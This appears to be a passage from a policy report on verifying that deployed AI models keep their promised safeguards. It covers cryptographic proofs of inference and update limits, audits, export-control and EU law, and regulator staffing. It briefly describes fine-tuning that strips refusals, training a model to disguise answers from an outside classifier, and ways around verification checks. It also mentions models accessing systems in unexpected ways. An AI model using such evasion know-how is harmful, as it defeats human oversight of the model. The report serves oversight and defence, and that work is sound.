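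The computation these proofs require has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), published the same month, presented another system and compared it with FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's overhead, and the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) gives its checking time.

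| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each word fragment uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Computing cost | 70 to 95 times overhead | Proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the reply |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | By default, one word fragment | The whole reply, including random choices |

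Sable is unsuitable for a closed model because its proofs gradually reveal information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. FlashProve avoids this but can serve at most 688,127 batches from each commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design for commercial services, removes the limit by hiding the weights again in every proof.

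Both systems also change the model slightly. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and on which requests they process together, so the same request can give different results. FlashProve and Sable use a version of the model that works in whole numbers and always gives the same result for the same request. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next word fragment matches the original's 86 percent of the time. For two related models, scores on general knowledge and math tests changed by less than two percentage points, but these tests don't measure refusals. If a developer used either system, the regulator would have to run its safety tests on the whole-number version, and the developer would have to give customers that version too.

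Proving that the approved model produced every reply would be far too expensive for a popular service, but checking a random sample may be enough. At 70 to 95 times the normal cost, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 to 10 percent to the developer's computing bill. If Larkfield secretly used another model for 1 percent of replies, a random sample of 299 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such reply. Larkfield would have to commit to each reply before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

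The lightweight scheme is much faster than any of these. It commits to the record of a model's computation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a small part of that record for checking. The revealed part includes some of the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model would need to limit how often anyone could request a check.

### Proving that an update was small

A commitment can't distinguish an update within agreed limits from any other update, so a proof that an update stayed within them would be useful. Shang and colleagues proposed such a proof in April 2026. The regulator starts with a commitment to the approved weights, W0. The developer trains a new version, W\*, commits to it, and proves that the difference, W\* − W0, is within the limits, without revealing either set of weights.

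Suppose part of Heron has only nine weights, in three rows:

| | W0 | W\* | W\* − W0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 2.1, 0, 1.2 | 0.1, 0, 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 1.2, 3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0, 0.4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme can limit the difference in three ways:

- Size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.5.
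- Rank is the number of independent patterns in the rows. Here it is 1, because the second row is twice the first and the third is zero. A common, cheap form of fine-tuning produces changes of low rank.
- The number of changed entries is 4.

Suppose the regulator allows a size of up to 0.6, a rank of up to 1 and up to four changed entries. This update passes. If Larkfield also changed the last weight from 2 to 2.3, the size would rise to 0.58, which is still allowed. But the rank would be 2 and the number of changed entries 5, so the update would exceed both limits.

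To check how many weights changed, the regulator picks a random multiplier for each weight after Larkfield has committed to W\* and to its list of changes. Larkfield must then prove that the actual differences, each times its multiplier, add up to the same total as the listed changes times theirs. If Larkfield left out the change of 0.3 and the multiplier for that weight was 7, the totals would differ by 2.1. The rank test similarly checks, at a random point, that the difference is a sum of a few simple patterns. To check the size of the changes, Larkfield adds them up with random plus and minus signs and proves that each total is below a threshold.

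Shang and colleagues tried the scheme on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights. Proving that a fine-tuned version met its limits took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. In separate tests, the scheme rejected all 500 updates that had twice the allowed rank and all 500 that changed five times the allowed number of entries.

The size test is less convincing. With the reported settings of 40 random totals and an error rate of 0.5 percent, the paper's formula accepts totals up to about 4.4 times the size limit. An update 1.5 times too large would rarely produce a total above that, so a standard approximation suggests it would pass about 87 percent of the time. But the paper reports rejecting 498 of 500 such updates, so the formula and the experiment don't seem to match. A regulator should want this explained before relying on a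 size limit.

The time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. At GPT-2's rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about 35 days on one core, or less than an hour on 1,000 cores. The actual time could be longer, because the prototype only simulated part of the cryptography.

More basically, a small change to a model does not prove that it behaves safely. Shang and colleagues write that their method constrains "how parameters change, not how the model behaves", and recommend combining it with tests of behavior. In the fine-tuning experiments, many of the models that lost refusals after harmless training had been fine-tuned with the low-rank method, so their updates could have met a rank limit. A rank limit is still useful because it rules out a wholesale replacement of the model and lets others check the developer's description of an update.

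The regulator should measure every update from the approved weights rather than from the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each met a size limit of 0.6 could together produce a change of up to 6.

Proofs of training would go further and show that a developer had trained a model in a stated way. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long these proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion weights, but only by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the times. It also notes that a developer can make one commitment to the released weights and reuse it in later audits.

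### Updates with a guaranteed minimum accuracy

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) try to guarantee that an updated model still meets a minimum accuracy on a chosen task. They calculate a safe region around the model's current weights, within which every possible version meets that minimum. If a later update would take the weights outside the region, they move them to the nearest point inside. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses.

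The calculation follows ranges of numbers through the model. For example, a tiny classifier might multiply an input of 2 by a weight of 1 and block the request if the result is above 1. If updates can move the weight anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, the result stays between 1.2 and 2.8, so the classifier always blocks the request. If the classifier has two such weights in a row, the result can fall to 0.72, and the guarantee fails. In large models with many layers, the calculated ranges become so wide that the early layers may have to stay almost frozen.

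The experiments were correspondingly small. One used an image network with two small convolutional layers and a final layer. Another used ResNet18, a modest image model, but updated only its final classifier. For language, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used companies' models to convert text into numerical summaries, then trained a single layer on those summaries to recognize hate speech or judge sentiment. They did not certify updates to the language models themselves.

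This might still be useful for a safety classifier that has a small trainable layer on top of a fixed model. Larkfield could adjust that layer to block fewer harmless requests while guaranteeing a minimum rate of catching harmful ones. The guarantee would apply to the average catch rate on requests like those in the test set, so it wouldn't rule out a new jailbreak. It would also depend on the size of that set. If the set has 1,000 randomly chosen examples, a calculated minimum of 90 percent on them supports a guarantee of only about 86 percent at 95 percent confidence.

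### Filtering and verification against a fine-tuner

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 ways of governing deployed AI models. It rates how ready each one is and how well it would work against different adversaries, including someone who fine-tunes the model to get around its safeguards. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, not experimental results. A second person checked the readiness ratings for seven of the methods and agreed on five.

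| Method | Moderately capable fine-tuner | Highly capable fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the model's outputs | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Rules on agents' actions, isolated tool use, off-switches | Partial | Inadequate |
| Hardware attestation | Adequate | Partial |
| Reports of capability tests | Adequate | Adequate |

Ansari explains that a fine-tuner can train a model to avoid triggering a filter, but can't easily hide that the model has changed. Attestation would reveal new weights, and a capability test might reveal new behavior. Verification therefore detects the change, but someone still has to act on the result.

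The low rating for filtering should be read with care, because Ansari deliberately scores each method as if it depended on the model. The study separately describes how fine-tuning would affect different kinds of safeguards. Fine-tuning can remove refusals trained into the weights, but rules in the software that runs the model survive unless the fine-tuner also controls that software. A separate classifier, usage limits, account checks and the power to suspend a user persist unless the fine-tuner controls the whole platform. A customer of Larkfield's fine-tuning service might still try to train Heron to disguise its answers from an outside classifier.

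The high rating for capability reports is probably too generous. Ansari acknowledges that the developer usually writes these reports and could test a different model, leave out bad results or skip the test. Attestation has a similar weakness with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it on an ordinary computer and never provide a signed statement. Attestation is therefore better than filtering mainly when the regulator or the platform can refuse to accept a model without proof.

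### What is ready to use

Regulators could require commitments immediately, since the hashing software is free and familiar. Attestation hardware is also on sale, and cloud companies rent out protected machines. But according to Ansari, who reviewed company documents from May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not offer attested replies through their main AI services. Ansari thinks they could within two or three years and that the obstacle is mostly their choice of products. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, which lets their own systems check it but doesn't prove to outsiders which model ran.

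In September, Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs were about five to ten years away, partly because researchers had demonstrated them only on small models. FlashProve's test two months later on a model with 401 billion weights makes that estimate look too pessimistic for occasional audits, though it may be reasonable for proving every reply. FlashProve, Sable and the proof that a safety filter ran are all working prototypes with public code. Jin and colleagues demonstrated the filter proof with a chatbot on Telegram. The limited-change scheme has only a partly simulated prototype, and nobody appears to have applied provably safe updates to all the weights of a large language model.

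An approval granted now could require Larkfield to file commitments to Heron, its classifier and their settings, and to file new ones before each update. It could also set a date for Larkfield to start attesting replies, beginning with the version that only 40 organizations may use. Proof of which software is running would be cheaper to provide for that version because it has fewer users, and more valuable because its safeguards are weaker.

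## Laws and agreements that allow inspection and withdrawal of approval

A fingerprint of a model's weights helps a regulator only if the law or agreement behind the approval requires the developer to provide it. The table compares seven of these laws and agreements.

| Instrument | Who may inspect, and what | Must the developer report changes? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export license with conditions | BIS: records, goods and sites | Yes, if they affect what it told BIS | Fines, prosecution, loss of the license |
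| Anthropic's June 30 commitments | Nobody has a clear right | Malicious activity, but apparently not changes to safeguards | Commerce may restore the license requirement |
| Executive order of June 2 | Government testers, before release, if the developer agrees | Unknown, because the framework is secret | No stated penalty |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires: its safety controls | No known duty | No legal penalty |
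| EU AI Act | European Commission or its experts: documents, the model, source code | Serious incidents and some changes in risk | Fines, restriction or recall |
| California's SB 53 | No routine inspector | Substantially modified models and serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No routine inspector | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

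### License conditions and the June letters

The Export Administration Regulations make it illegal for an exporter to violate the conditions of a license. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a civil fine for each violation of about $374,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Act also lets officials inspect an exporter's records, issue subpoenas and make end-use checks.

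Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted only certain users of Mythos 5 from these requirements. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes him as writing that other requirements "remain in effect until further notice". If Anthropic had given access to a foreign company outside the annex, it would have exported the model without a license, assuming the requirement was lawful.

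The June 30 letter withdrew the license requirement altogether, so there was no longer a license to attach conditions to. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports only one consequence for a broken commitment, which is that Commerce may restore the requirement. A breach therefore doesn't appear to be a violation in itself, and BIS probably couldn't fine Anthropic for one. BIS could punish Anthropic only if it first restored the requirement and Anthropic then ignored it.

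Commerce can also act if "circumstances change", so it doesn't have to prove a breach. This gives officials plenty of freedom but makes the commitments worth less to both sides, since Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose its approval. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Lying to federal officials about the safeguards can be a crime whether or not a license exists. The export regulations also treat statements made to BIS as continuing in effect, so a person who made one must tell the agency promptly if a material fact changes.

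That rule could matter for Fable 5.1, which lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. If Anthropic had told BIS in June that Fable would block such work, Commerce could argue that the company had to report the change in September. But nobody appears to have tested the rule on talks about removing a license requirement. Writing a duty to report changes into the approval would be much safer.

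### Whether Commerce had the power to act

The threat to restore the controls depends on whether the original order was lawful. BIS had used "is informed" letters before, including for Nvidia's sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The June letter was new in applying to an AI model and to people who only send it questions.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

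Critics object that the order went further than either ground allows. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national in the world. Export law controls "technology" that is necessary to develop, produce or use something, and the letter didn't specify what the models were necessary for. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

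The hardest question for Commerce is whether a user who only sees answers has received the technology. Harvard Law Review suggests that the government might cite the risk of distillation, the training of a rival model on the answers. But BIS has written that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Its deemed export rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, which seems similar to distillation.

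The government has a better argument about the danger itself. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Commerce would also have a much stronger case if it controlled transfers of the weights, which are easier to describe as technology. Such controls would do little about a jailbreak of a hosted model, however, because the attacker never receives the weights.

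Members of Congress also objected to how the decision was made. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed to a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Amazon's call to the White House, Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which hasn't published one.

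Skipping the review is defensible when officials think a dangerous model is already in public use, because the usual 30 days for each department would be far too slow. If other departments were also left out of the June 30 decision to lift the controls, that is harder to defend, because a month's delay would have been costly for Anthropic but not dangerous.

A court may never settle the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A developer resisting a second order would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, probably while the developer's model was offline.

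BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a general control. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary classification that BIS already applies to new technologies, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. This would address the complaint about secret standards, but not the complaint about treating access as an export.

### The executive order and the charge of secret licensing

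President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers show their most capable models to the government before release. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, explains that the government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

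The order describes access before release, so it offers little help to an inspector months later. The early tests could still provide a baseline, but only for officials allowed to see them. Officials set the threshold for covered models through a classified process, and in August they finalized the rest of the framework without publishing it.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order and the action against Anthropic together amount to licensing, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. After Commerce shut down Anthropic's models, OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse a request to delay GPT-5.6. Axios used language usually applied to permits when it reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad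 launch.

The administration responds that participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily bring more national security. But when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

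Kessler's reply largely concedes the critics' point. A developer may decline to take part, but it must consider that Commerce might then restrict its model. The critics' case would be weaker if they considered all government review illegitimate, but most don't. The Center for American Progress, for example, wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

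For verification, the missing standards matter more than whether this is called licensing. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. The government has a fair reason to keep its test prompts secret, since developers could train their models to pass them, but it could still publish the required block rates and the rules for retesting after an update. Publishing these would also help smaller developers. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) worry that a private rulebook gives some companies a head start.

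### The White House Accord and its auditors

Executives from six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
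- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

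On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" for the board committees to meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

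An auditor can start in December by learning how a company works, but it can't assess compliance with the company's minimum standards until the company adopts them, which may be as late as the end of January. Since the standards are internal, two companies could also pass audits of quite different strictness.

The published descriptions don't specify what an auditor may examine. Assessing "whether those controls are working" could mean reading the company's policies and interviewing staff, or it could mean attacking the safety classifier and comparing the running model with the approved weights. Both would fit the accord's wording, but only the second would give a regulator much evidence about whether the controls work.

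It is also unclear how much attention auditors will pay to misuse by customers. The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats, which should cover a classifier such as Fable 5's. But the White House statement of December 3 emphasizes models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Several of the companies had recently disclosed such incidents. Auditors could investigate those thoroughly while barely testing whether customers can jailbreak the model.

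The auditor reports to the board, and no published term requires anyone to share its findings with the government. The task force has separately told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But incident reports cover only failures that have happened and been discovered, while an audit could reveal a weak safeguard that nobody has yet exploited.

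An audit arranged by the company being audited can go wrong, as it did at Facebook. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy program every two years. PwC, an accounting firm, reviewed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found the controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

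In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and gained the power to approve or remove the company's assessor, who now had to gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers said. The White House could ask for the same two changes under the accord. They would make the audits much more useful if the auditors also had skilled staff.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

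The European Union's AI Act gives the clearest legal right to inspect a model. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the ordinary software interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, contrasts these powers with the US order because the EU powers are based on a published statute, while the US threshold is classified.

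The Commission can use Article 92 only if it finds the documents insufficient for judging compliance or is investigating a systemic risk, so it can't use the article for routine monthly visits. A credible report of a serious new jailbreak would probably qualify, but simply wanting to know whether a classifier had changed might not. Officials can still test a hosted model through ordinary accounts, and the results might give them grounds to use Article 92.

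Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Most leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires them to send the Commission a report on each such model's risks and safeguards, and to update it if they have reason to think the report's case for the model's safety no longer holds. The developer makes the first judgment about whether a change requires an update. A change that made a classifier block far fewer attacks should require one, but a change that only made it block fewer harmless biology questions probably wouldn't.

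The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access for an evaluation, or giving misleading information. The Commission can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under Article 93, if a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and close the case. The June 30 letter had no such mechanism. A European version of the Anthropic settlement could therefore have had legal force without a license. The article on fines doesn't explicitly mention breaches of such commitments, so the Commission might have to order specific measures or show that the developer had broken another duty before it could impose a fine. It would still start from a published legal procedure.

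Access may still cause arguments. RUSI notes that the code does not define the "appropriate access" that outside evaluators should get, and that developers hesitate to open their models to the AI Office, the Commission's AI body, because it is a regulator.

### Companies that fine-tune someone else's model

Under the AI Act, a company that modifies a model can count as the developer of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say this should happen only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

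Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes close to the one-third threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion word fragments, so another company would have to train it on roughly 5 trillion more to reach a third. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples removed many of the model's refusals. If each example averaged 500 fragments, one pass through that data would be 800,000 fragments, or about one six-millionth of the threshold.

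The threshold is reasonable for its main purpose of sparing small companies from documenting a model they barely changed, but computing power is a poor measure of whether safeguards still work after a modification. Under the guidelines, the one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could in theory treat a small modification as significant if it greatly increased the systemic risk, though a company that fine-tuned a model for its insurance customers would have little reason to expect this.

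California's law has a similar gap. It applies to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, counting their own later fine-tuning. It doesn't cover a company that downloads a large open-weight model and removes its refusals with a few dollars' worth of computing. Other laws may punish what the company does with the model, but neither of the two laws discussed here requires it to check the refusals before using the model.

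When a conditional approval covers a fine-tuning service, contracts can fill the gap. Larkfield could require every customer that fine-tunes Heron to accept an automatic safety test, and could refuse to run versions that fail. For weights that anyone can download, the license could require the same test, but Larkfield would have no practical way to find out who had skipped it.

### California and New York

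California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

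The law gives no official a routine right to test a model or inspect its safeguards. Its most useful provision for verification can make a large developer liable for failing to follow its own framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework that a classifier would block a certain share of cyberattack requests, California's attorney general could sue if it blocked fewer, which Commerce probably couldn't do under the June 30 letter.

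Developers can get around this by writing vague frameworks. They can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The definition of an incident leaves out some important events. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft when it happens, which is when the report would be most useful.

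Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act.

A million dollars is a small fine for a leading AI company, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force it to hand over documents. The state laws may also be more fragile than the EU's, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

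### Cadence, Applied Materials and the size of penalties

Two recent cases illustrate export penalties. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in total. It had sold design tools to a Chinese military university on a US blacklist, and some staff had used another name for the customer. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, through a South Korean subsidiary without the necessary licenses.

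The Applied Materials fine was twice the value of the equipment, the legal maximum. The deterrent effect of such a fine also depends on the chance of being caught. If half of the $126 million in sales was profit, a company that cared only about money would expect to gain from the sales if it thought the chance of a fine was below one in four. Real companies also worry about prosecution and their reputations, so this calculation understates the deterrent.

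Both penalties came late, for sales Cadence made from 2015 to 2021 and shipments Applied Materials made in 2021 and 2022. A developer that weakened a safeguard could replace the model several times before a similar case ended. Both companies had sold goods without a license, so neither case shows how BIS treats a company that breaks the conditions of its license.

The formula for fines works badly for hosted models because each transaction is worth so little. Suppose Larkfield gave one unapproved organization access to Heron's restricted version for $50,000 a year. Twice the value would be $100,000, so the higher fixed maximum of about $374,000 would apply. If BIS treated each of the organization's 200 users as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $75 million. An approval should define what counts as one violation so that the maximum fine is not left open to dispute.

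The other available sanction is withdrawing the model, which works only if the developer still controls it. Forrest (2026) warns in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that government action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models.

### Writing inspection rights into an approval

Commerce could have made Anthropic's promises conditions of a license instead of removing the license requirement. Breaking them would then have been a violation, and BIS could have used its existing powers to inspect the records. But the conditions would apply only while a license was required, so they would lapse if a court decided that access to a hosted model is not an export.

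A signed agreement would avoid that problem because the developer would have agreed to its duties. The FTC's settlements are a reasonable model. A company accepts outside assessments for a fixed number of years, and the FTC can seek penalties if the company breaks the terms. A federal agency would need legal authority to make and enforce such an agreement, and Congress could remove any doubt about that authority by granting it.

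For Heron, the agreement could let inspectors open test accounts, see the classifier's settings and logs, and compare the running model with the approved weights. Larkfield would report any change to the model or its safeguards before customers received it, or within 24 hours for an emergency repair. Its outside auditor would send the regulator the same report it sent the board.

The agreement could also match the sanction to the failure. Larkfield might pay a fixed sum for each day a report was late. If Heron's block rate fell clearly below 95 percent, Larkfield could have two weeks to repair the classifier and would take no new customers until the classifier passed another test. The regulator could suspend the restricted version at once if outsiders were using it, with a hearing within ten days so that Larkfield could challenge the evidence.

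## Staff, skills and money needed for inspection

A regulator's right to open test accounts and read a developer's logs is of little use without staff to exercise it. BIS publishes a yearly count of its checks, which gives some idea of how many a given number of inspectors can do.

### How BIS staffs its checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it made about six checks for every 100 applications, though some checks concerned exports that needed no license.

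Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each averaged about 135 checks that year, or roughly three per working week.

Countries too far from any officer depend on visits by pairs of agents from the United States. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' majority staff report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) found that a pair makes 25 to 30 checks in a week. At five or six visits a day, agents can confirm that a company exists and has the goods, but have little time to check whether it is meeting its license conditions. BIS could afford to visit each of these countries only once every two or three years.

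The subcommittee also found gaps in places with a known risk. Four US chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022, and public reports had identified firms in both countries that helped Russia obtain chips. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks in Armenia related to Russian diversion and none in Georgia. One officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. The servers in the Supermicro case allegedly passed through that region.

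BIS's enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, and asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The request would raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The 25 may include analysts or unfilled posts, so it is unclear how far BIS has already expanded from 12 officers. BIS's total funding would rise from $235 million to $450 million under the request, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

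More officers would let BIS visit more places, but it would also need more specialists to avoid a larger backlog. Many of the delays that auditors found came after the visit, when specialists had to rate the check and follow up on it.

### Growth without a workforce plan

In its 2025 review, GAO found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a 52 percent increase after inflation. BIS gained 182 funded positions, for a total of 585, but 104 of the new ones went to an office that deals with foreign technology in US supply chains. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant.

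| | 2013 | Latest year in GAO's review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) | +53% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) | +46% |
| Positions in licensing and related work | 217 | 218 (2024) | None |
| Positions in enforcement | 171 | 247 (2024) | +44% |

Enforcement staff grew about as fast as the number of checks, while licensing staff handled about 50% more applications with almost no added positions. These figures don't show whether either group had enough people, because BIS didn't record how long each task took or how many staff it needed.

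BIS last assessed its whole workload in 2016. The assessment was supposed to guide five years of budgets, but BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and the employees who worked on it later left. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for a new assessment in March 2024, but didn't provide the model. Officials also said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

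An agency with an unpredictable budget has reason to know which work it would drop if money ran short. GAO recommended that Commerce develop a long-term workforce plan, and Commerce agreed. An AI regulator could cheaply avoid the same planning gap by recording the hours and computing cost of every test from the start.

### How large the AI testing bodies are

CAISI is much smaller than BIS. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, puts the current figure at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also uses $15 million and reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million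 to $90 million.

CAISI doesn't publish its headcount on its careers page. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other internal costs, and adds about 30 percent for further overhead, contractors and computing. At those rates, $10 million to $15 million would pay for about 22 to 33 people. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's new initials, lists six teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

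CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that developers still hadn't released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's agreements with developers cover tests both before and after release, but NIST doesn't say how many evaluations were of each kind.

CAISI's published work on models after their release is mostly about Chinese ones. NIST's news page lists CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August. CAISI therefore seems to have kept publishing on Chinese models after officials told it to pause public reports. These tests can be useful, but they don't show whether an American developer has kept a promise.

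Checking that developers maintain the safeguards they promised isn't clearly part of CAISI's job, either. Its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers dangerous capabilities, foreign models and voluntary standards, but doesn't mention promised safeguards. CAISI does have a team that tests for jailbreaks, so it could take on this work if it had the staff and a clear instruction.

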